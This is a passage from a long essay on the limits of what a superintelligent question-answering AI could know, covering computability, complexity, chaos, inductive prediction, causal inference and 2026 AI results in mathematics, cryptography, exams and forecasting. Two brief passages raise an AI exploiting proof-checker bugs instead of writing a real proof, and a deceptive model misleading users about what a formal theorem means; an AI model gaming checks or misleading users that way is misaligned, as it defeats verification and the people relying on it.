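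The paradox can stop applying to a skill. Telling a cat from a dog in a photograph was once a standard example of something that animals do easily and computers can't. Then researchers collected millions of labeled photographs, and within a few years neural networks could do it very well. A skill seems to stop being hard for machines once there are plenty of examples to learn from and an easy way to tell success from failure.

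Mathematics has a written record going back thousands of years, and a proof checker can reject a bad step in a fraction of a second. An AI system can therefore fail at a proof a million times and keep only the attempt that works. A cat halfway up a wall gets one attempt and has a few tenths of a second to correct it. A robot practicing the same leap has to be picked up, and sometimes repaired, after each failure. Simulators help, but they are least accurate about friction, soft materials and contact, which cause much of the difficulty.

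An oracle's work is mostly on the easy side of this divide, so a system could be superhuman at answering questions and still move worse than a cat. The exceptions are subjects in which experts know more than they can write down. A surgeon can feel how tightly to pull a thread, but very little of that knowledge is in textbooks. An oracle that had learned from text might choose the right operation but give poor advice on how tightly to stitch.

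## What can be known without acting

When an oracle lacks data, people can often collect them. Textbooks don't convey a surgeon's feel for how tightly to pull a thread, for example, but people could record it, perhaps with a force sensor on the needle holder. Even with complete data about the world, though, an oracle could not answer every question. Some are impossible for any machine to answer, and others would take longer to compute than the universe has existed. Agents have the same limits, so these are not reasons to prefer an agent to an oracle.

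### Questions no machine can answer

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a company sells an oracle that always gets this right. A customer could write a program that contains a copy of the oracle, uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The program runs forever if the copy predicts that it will stop, and stops if the copy predicts that it will run forever. The oracle is wrong either way, so nobody can build one that is always right. A milder case of the same problem is a forecast that a bridge will collapse, which can turn out wrong because the city closes the bridge in response.

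This rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out settling the question for any particular program. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until November 2026, when the computer-checked proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude showed that it won't. In 2024 a group of mostly amateurs settled whether each Turing machine with five states and two symbols stops. Of those that do, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps.

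Kurt Gödel found a similar limit on proof. Any consistent list of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a program could print out leaves some true statements unprovable. Like a human mathematician, an oracle could add stronger axioms, but it couldn't prove from the old ones that the new ones were consistent.

### Questions that cost too much to answer exactly

Chess has perhaps 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ years to finish, roughly a billion times the age of the universe. Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, but add that this may hardly matter, because engines that search a tiny fraction of the possibilities already play extremely well.

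Solving a game may also take less computation than its number of positions suggests. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team needed to examine only around 10¹⁴ of them to prove that perfect play leads to a draw. They could skip most positions because a proof needs just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

The best-known open question about how much computation problems require is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, a computer can quickly check that an exam timetable has no clashes, but finding such a timetable may take very long. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

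A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no method can quickly solve every possible timetabling problem, but it wouldn't show that any real school's timetable is hard. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip. A proof of P ≠ NP would also apply to both people and machines, so it couldn't show that machines won't surpass people.

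Finding a formal proof of a given length is an NP problem, because a computer can quickly check each step of a proposed proof. If P = NP, and the method were fast in practice as well as in theory, a computer could find any reasonably short proof almost as easily as it can check one. Mathematicians would then have a superhuman oracle for theorems. If P ≠ NP, machines, like people, have to keep finding proofs by partial methods that sometimes fail.

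A limit would matter in practice only if it also covered approximate answers. Theorists know a few such limits. One concerns a long list of conditions, each of which forbids one of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no choices. Tossing a coin for every choice satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, if P ≠ NP, no quick method can guarantee noticeably more than that, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such results are much rarer than results about exact answers, and that for many problems the only way to learn how good a shortcut can be is to find it and run it. Some of the conjectured limits may also be false. Their list of AI results from 2026 includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP about how long certain problems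 must take to solve.

Hard problems also make an oracle's advice valuable, and sometimes dangerous. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe a defender who must divide guards of different strengths between two targets. An attacker's best plan depends on whether the guards can be split into two groups of exactly equal strength, which is hard to determine when there are many guards. If an oracle publishes the defender's best plan, the attacker can tell from it whether an equal split exists. If one does, the attacker should go for the weaker target two-thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. If P equalled NP, the attacker wouldn't need the oracle's help.

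### Forecasts that run out

For some systems, the only way to learn what they will do is to follow their rules one step at a time, even for someone who knows all the rules. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls this computational irreducibility.

Chaotic systems add a second difficulty, because small errors in the starting measurements grow. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. If instruments become k times more precise, the forecast stays useful for an extra

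2 × log₂(k) days

If forecast errors double every two days, making the instruments 1,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days. Another twenty days would take another thousandfold improvement. Gaining a year would require instruments about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate, which is impossible. The gain is even smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as single storm clouds double within hours.

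Even a superintelligent oracle therefore can't tell a farmer whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next June. It can give the right probability, but a table of rainfall in past Junes gives nearly the same one. Averages can be predicted without tracking individual storms. We already know that July will be warmer than January, for example, and a good climate model might be very useful.

### The least data a predictor needs

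In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns from data as efficiently as any machine can, averaged over all the rules a computer could follow. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the programs vote on what comes next:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with the data x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The chance that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). After 0101010101, the program "print 01 forever" is shorter than "print 01 five times, then print 1 forever", so the predictor gives 0 a high probability.

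The predictor makes few mistakes in learning a rule. Suppose the data come from a program 1,000 bits long, which starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Whenever the predictor gives the correct next symbol less than an even chance, the programs that failed to predict it hold more than half of the remaining weight, and they are eliminated. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the program that produces the data is never eliminated. The total can therefore halve at most 1,000 times, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long it runs.

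Even a superintelligent machine needs some minimum amount of data to identify the true rule. Three hundred yes-or-no observations can tell apart at most 2³⁰⁰ rules, so if 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules are equally plausible at the start, a machine that has seen only those 300 answers can't pick out the true one. Greater intelligence can bring the amount of data a machine needs closer to the minimum. Language models and people both seem to need far more than the minimum on many subjects, which leaves a superintelligent oracle plenty of room to do better with the same records.

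Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because that would require knowing which programs will ever produce more output, which would mean solving the halting problem. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a large network on a huge body of text can be viewed as a limited approximation to it, though they call the arguments for this incomplete. The ideal predictor is also passive, and its guarantee covers only the stream of data it receives. If a hospital's records contain no patient who took two drugs together, the guarantee does not cover the effects of the combination.

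### Chosen tests and given records

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much of a drug it takes to kill a strain of bacteria. The threshold is between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and any dose above it works. A researcher who can choose the doses tries 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the remaining range. Ten tests locate the threshold to within a milligram. Someone who has only the results of randomly chosen doses needs on the order of a thousand results for the same precision, because n random doses lie about 1,000/n milligrams apart.

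Records of what people happened to do can be less informative than records of randomly chosen trials. If doctors have only ever prescribed 100 or 400 milligrams of a drug, a million patient files won't locate a threshold at 230. But being able to choose which tests to run doesn't always help. If one bottle in a thousand is contaminated and each test covers a single bottle, a clever choice of bottle is no better than a random one.

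The difference between watching and acting is sharper when the question is about causes. In these invented records, doctors gave drug B mostly to the patients who looked worst:

| Patients | Died with drug B | Died without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild infection | 1 of 100 | 18 of 900 |
| Severe infection | 180 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| All | 181 of 1,000 | 58 of 1,000 |

The drug halves the death rate both among patients who looked more ill and among those who looked less ill, yet overall, patients who took it died three times as often. An oracle that had the death rates for each group could work out that the drug saves lives. If nobody recorded how ill each patient looked, it would have only the overall death rates, which are equally consistent with a drug that saves lives and one that kills. Neither more records of the same kind nor a better oracle would help. A randomized trial would settle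 the question because a coin toss, rather than how ill patients look, would decide who gets the drug.

Genewein and colleagues mention a related problem with learning to make decisions from records of what other people did. For example, if doctors prescribed drug B when they saw something alarming, a model trained on their records could treat its own recommendation of drug B as evidence that the patient is severely ill. Keeping track of who wrote what, as Scientist AI is meant to do, should help.

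An oracle that learns passively from text can still learn from experiments that other people ran. Medical journals contain the results of many thousands of trials. Records also describe accidents that work like trials. If one hospital ran out of drug B for a month, the patients who arrived that month missed it for reasons unrelated to their health.

When the existing record isn't enough, people can run the experiments that the oracle recommends, which was the reply to Gwern's capability argument. Suppose the goal is to find a threshold dose for bacteria that take two days to grow, and the staff need a day to read the oracle's advice and set up each new test. Ten tests in a row, each halving the range, would take thirty days, while an agent with its own robot would take twenty. But the staff could instead test 31 evenly spaced doses at once, which divides the range into 32 parts, and then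 test 31 more within the right part. That locates the threshold equally well in two rounds, or six days, though it takes 62 tests instead of ten. So an oracle that plans its experiments well can be faster than an agent that plans them badly, even when people run the tests. The oracle is much slower only when each step has to wait for the last and people are much slower than the experiment.

### Whether a machine can find new concepts

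Experiments help only a system that can think of something worth testing. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, suspects that current models can't get beyond the concepts people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier. People had to form the concept of force from experiences such as pushing and falling, whereas a language model gets it ready-made. The model might combine such concepts at superhuman speed without ever adding a new one.

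The premises come from Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which is mainly about consciousness. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, and they count as ones and zeros only because somebody has chosen a threshold. Lerchner argues that computation is always a description of this kind, and that it needs a mapmaker, an agent with experiences who sorts the continuous world into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness but can't have it. The abstraction barrier is the further claim that a machine without experience can rearrange the symbols it received but can't draw new ones from the physical world.

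Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, an oracle needs only concepts that improve its answers, and it doesn't have to experience them. A defender of oracles therefore doesn't have to show that machines can be conscious, though a critic on LessWrong, in *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, calls the impossibility of machine consciousness absurd because there is nothing magical about biological brains. The video model V-JEPA learned to expect that things don't vanish behind a screen, although its training contained no labels for objects. Lerchner could reply that people chose the cameras and the pixels, but they didn't choose the regularity that the model learned.

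The evidence that models often fail to find the right concept is more troubling than the philosophical arguments. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*, describes an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravitation. It came up with a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would have favored the single correct law, because one short law takes fewer bits than a separate law for every system. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* compares the gap to the one between Kepler, whose theory didn't explain the planets' motions, and Newton, whose theory did. The model was trained on orbits, though, and a system that had also read about physics,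 or that could write and test formulas, might do much better.

Mullainathan himself was impressed when, in May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. It still drew on ideas already in the literature. Genewein and colleagues describe the difference using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas, and creating a new field, as the founders of quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far mostly on the first two levels.

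They also imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that it could derive general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That seems right, but no person could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries and the work of thousands of people. A fairer test would give the model all the knowledge that Einstein had.

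### The 1911 test

At the India AI summit in February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is an unusually good test for an oracle because Einstein developed the theory without doing experiments of his own.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models would fail to discover general relativity because they have no mechanism for abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. He writes that they are good at induction, or finding a rule that fits many cases, and are getting good at deduction, or applying a known rule to a case. But there was almost nothing for induction to work on, because Newton's theory had hardly any errors. Its best-known failure,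 a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, looked like the pull of an undiscovered planet. Einstein made progress by imagining himself in a falling elevator, and Zahavy thinks machines will need simulated physical worlds to do anything similar.

The scarcity of measurements doesn't quite establish this, because Einstein had another kind of evidence. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light, so the two theories contradicted each other. Loránd Eötvös had also measured with great precision that all materials fall at the same rate, which is consistent with Newton's theory but not explained by it. A machine looking for contradictions in the published literature could have found both clues. It might still not have invented curved spacetime, and Zahavy may well be right that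 the invention is the hard part.

The choice of year matters too. Einstein published the basic idea behind the elevator thought experiment in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun's gravity bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. A model trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would have read this work, so it would have to finish a theory that Einstein had already started.

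For this test, researchers have to train a new model on old text, and several groups have done so. Telling a current model to forget the last century doesn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that a modern model given this kind of instruction still uses later knowledge, especially when the link to the question is indirect.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described experiments to it that physicists could already perform, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and also gave it the elevator thought experiment. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, imitating the style of old physics books without following the physics.

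The largest such model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). General relativity was published before that cutoff, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Among other tests, its makers measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

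They also asked it to write computer programs in Python, although it had read nothing about digital computers. For each task, they showed it a few example programs and gave it a hundred attempts at a new one. It succeeded occasionally, always with a single line of code or a small change to an example. In its best result, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. A model of the same design trained on the modern web did far better, but its training data included a lot of code. Talkie's ability improves slowly with size.

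We can't yet learn much from these models about what a superintelligent oracle could discover, because they are small and their training text is poorly transcribed. The 260 billion tokens are less than a hundredth of the text that LeCun estimates current models train on. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text transcribed by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which nobody expected to make a discovery like relativity.

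A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. Old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, and some archives list the wrong dates. Talkie's training text included facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. The final training that teaches a model to hold a conversation can also add modern influences, and an early version of talkie wrote in listicles after a modern Claude model graded it.

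*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to catch such leaks, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. This works for wars and elections, but it could miss a hint about spacetime in a single sentence of a reprinted textbook's preface. An apparent rediscovery would be convincing only if the model showed its steps, so that physicists could see whether it had reasoned to the answer or remembered it.

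### Mathematics, records, laboratories and people

Mathematics depends least on the outside world, since a proof checker can test the answers, and it is where AI has had its strongest results so far. A method for settling every mathematical question remains out of reach, as it always has been for human mathematicians.

In subjects that depend on existing records, an oracle can learn whatever the records allow, which may be much more than people have learned from them. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to trace the spread of alchemical knowledge and decode 17th-century letters. He thinks groups of historians working with such models would now make many advances, which wasn't the case a year earlier. The models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the sources are digitized, and somebody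 can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Many historical questions don't meet the last condition. If the only letter that explained a king's decision burned in 1666, an oracle can at most estimate how probable each explanation is.

In laboratory science, an oracle could learn some things from existing data, but others would require new experiments. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century. An oracle could find much more in data of this kind. For a new drug, it could shorten the list of candidates from thousands to a handful and design the trial, but somebody would still have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

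Human affairs are the hardest to predict. Whether two countries will be at war in five years depends on choices that nobody has made yet, secrets, and small accidents whose effects grow. Governments may also read the forecast and react to it. By one common count, there have been only about a hundred wars between states since 1816, too few to separate dozens of possible causes, and nobody can run a trial. Smaller questions about people can be much easier. A tax office can learn which of two reminder letters works better by sending each to randomly chosen households and counting who pays. An oracle could improve those letters quickly, but it might predict the next war only slightly better than a good historian.

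## How good current systems' answers are

The best AI systems of late 2026 have answered mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations. Their forecasts of world events are about as accurate as professional forecasters'. Yet popular chatbots still give wrong answers to questions about how to vote. The gap between current AI and a superintelligent oracle varies greatly by subject, and so does a user's ability to check the answers.

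### Mathematics

OpenAI refuted the Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the first time a language model had settled a fairly well-known open problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for a fluid pushed by an outside force can break down in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI wrote the whole result in the proof language Lean. In October it released 722 mathematics papers at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

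The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every x above 2,657, the estimate is off by less than

√x × ln(x) / 8π

There are almost 51 million primes up to a billion, and the estimate is about 1,700 too high, which is within the formula's error limit of about 26,000. Mathematicians had checked a huge number of cases by computer, but no number of cases could show that the limit always holds.

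A Lean proof does show this, provided the computer has checked the right claim. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains the appeal to mathematicians, who otherwise have to check their work repeatedly and may still find that a tiny error has ruined it.

A Lean file contains both a statement and a proof, and the computer can't check that the statement means what people think it means. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

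Buzzard found that 290 of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves only one of its corollaries. Three other papers, which had no Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

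The Riemann proof is much easier to trust, because people had written the Lean statement before there was a proof. The statement was already in *Mathlib*, the main library of human-checked Lean mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks people made within a day of the release: dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement.

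The proof checkers that accepted every step could have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an AI try this without being asked to. He had also just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and that checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

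The hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Levent Alpöge's attempt at a version of the proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but a mathematician who hoped the proof would contain ideas for other problems has so far got very little from it.

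Alpöge also did more than ask a machine for the proof. He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Williams reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft of a possible proof made without AI, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared his work with others months before Alpöge's announcement. If it holds up, Claude helped with something a person could also do without AI, though everyone else had failed for 167 years.

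### VP, VNP and P versus NP

On November 23 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger grids, each product takes one number from every row and every column. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that no comparable shortcut can compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

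Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations for an n-by-n grid must grow at least as fast as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. A polynomial such as n¹⁰ can be written as 2^(10 × log n). The exponent in Anthropic's bound is c × log n multiplied by the cube root of log n, and that cube root eventually exceeds any fixed number, so the bound eventually outgrows every polynomial. This can take a very long time. If c is 1, it doesn't overtake n¹⁰ until n reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

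OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the gap between the proven bounds and the best known method is still enormous.

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't settle P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains that circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers. For instance, a computer can try random inputs to quickly test whether such a circuit ever outputs anything but zero, but the corresponding question about very simple circuits of ANDs and ORs is as hard as any problem in NP.

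P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He thinks a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach. One reader replied that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres must have looked just as hopeless, since proving it required ruling out every possible arrangement, but it was eventually proved. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

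An AI's failure to solve an open problem doesn't show that it falls short of people, because people haven't solved the problem either. Several times in one autumn, AI systems guided by people did work in mathematics close to what the Google DeepMind standard for superintelligence requires. Evidence of reliability is missing, because the companies don't publish all the problems their systems tried and failed to solve.

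### When a machine can check the answer

Mathematics is a favorable case for an oracle because a checker turns a system that is rarely right into one that is almost always right. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof succeed one time in a thousand, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

If a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 10,000 attempts have a 99.995% chance of including at least one correct proof. A proof checker throws away the roughly 9,990 bad proofs, and the user sees only a good one. If the question is what caused a war, 10,000 attempts might also include ten excellent answers, but nobody has a program that can find them. Taking the most common answer helps when the wrong answers differ from each other, but not when most of the attempts make the same mistake.

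A proof checker also makes the system's honesty much less important. A deceptive model still couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker. It could mislead users only about what the theorem means, so establishing that meaning has become the hard part of the work.

In October, OpenAI announced a Lean proof of the first part of the prize problem on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. This part is to prove that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The second part, which was still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle can't be arbitrarily light.

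The five experts who examined the proof found that its validity was the easiest part to check, because a computer can do it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction was based on. A user without their knowledge of physics would not have noticed either problem.

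Checking that the definitions behind a formal statement are right gets harder as the subject gets more complex. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. Buzzard notes that the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

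People can also check an answer if it is short enough. In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas almost entirely by itself. They then verified and simplified the argument. Aaronson says the problem was huge and had been open for decades, and that his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on it.

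### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A case from October 2026 is closer to what most people imagine an oracle doing. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on elliptic curves that the US government standardized in 2000. The curves were generated from long numbers called "seeds", which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explaining where the seeds came from. Some cryptographers suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

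In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had taken under half an hour to work out where the curves' seeds came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. People had spent years guessing phrases because an NSA employee remembered the seeds coming from a joke phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had announced a bounty for the answer.

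Valsorda reproduced the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Anyone else can do the same by running the generator from the right starting time and comparing the output with the published seeds. A chance match is practically impossible because each seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values. Even a search through a trillion combinations of generators and starting times would have a probability of less than one in 10³⁶ of matching a given seed.

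Claude answered this question about a historical fact by calculation, without affecting anything outside the computer. People had failed because they trusted a plausible recollection, and Claude succeeded with a different hypothesis. Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the answer. But very few historical questions are like this. The seeds were a complete and exact record of the event that produced them, while a king's decision in 1666 leaves no number that an explanation has to reproduce. This is also one success that a company chose to announce, and it doesn't show how often the same model fails on similar puzzles.

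### Examinations written by experts

Examinations don't have this selection problem, because every model gets the same questions and the failures count. Their scores have risen very quickly:

| Test | Early result | Result in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a revised version (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, questions from many disciplines | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |
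| HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of these questions | none | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the FrontierMath result and says that GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, then declared the tier saturated. The score on Humanity's Last Exam is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the HLE-Diamond score is from Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

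A saturated test can no longer show which of two strong systems is better, because a system that can barely solve these problems and one that solves them easily would both score about 97%. The few remaining failures may also be mistakes in the answer key, which is a serious possibility with expert exams. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published evidence.

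Even a perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam would be evidence of broad knowledge, but not that a system knows more than the experts who wrote the answers. No single person could answer three-quarters of the questions, but a large committee of specialists presumably could if each answered those in their own field. The score with tools isn't directly comparable with the 8% from early 2025, which models scored without tools.

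The 26% of questions that Claude Fable 5.2 got wrong may matter more to an oracle's users than the 74% it got right, unless its stated confidence shows which answers are likely to be wrong. The models tested in the paper that introduced the exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025) also had to state their confidence. It differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points, because they were sure of nearly all their answers even though almost all were wrong.

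### Forecasting

Forecasts are a better test of calibration, since nobody knows the outcome when a model makes one. Simply counting the correct forecasts is a poor way to score them. Someone who says every week that no great earthquake will strike Los Angeles will be right almost every time without knowing anything about earthquakes.

Forecasters use the Brier score instead. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast that there is an 80% chance of rain:

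It rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

It stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Knowledge can't reduce the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance. If the true chance of rain is 80%, even a perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.16. This limits how far any oracle can outperform good human forecasters, and the possible margin may be small on questions that depend mostly on chance.

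ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of questions. Software generates the "dataset" questions from records such as economic statistics and share prices, while the "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index on which a perfect forecast scores 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

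In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, uses a scaffold that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyze the reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one in the same direction would occur 41% of the time. It was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

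The people in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions about a different period, so the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on the new ones. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that models that keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from a fixed point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, which is hard to reconcile with parity unless the models improved a lot between the two sets of results.

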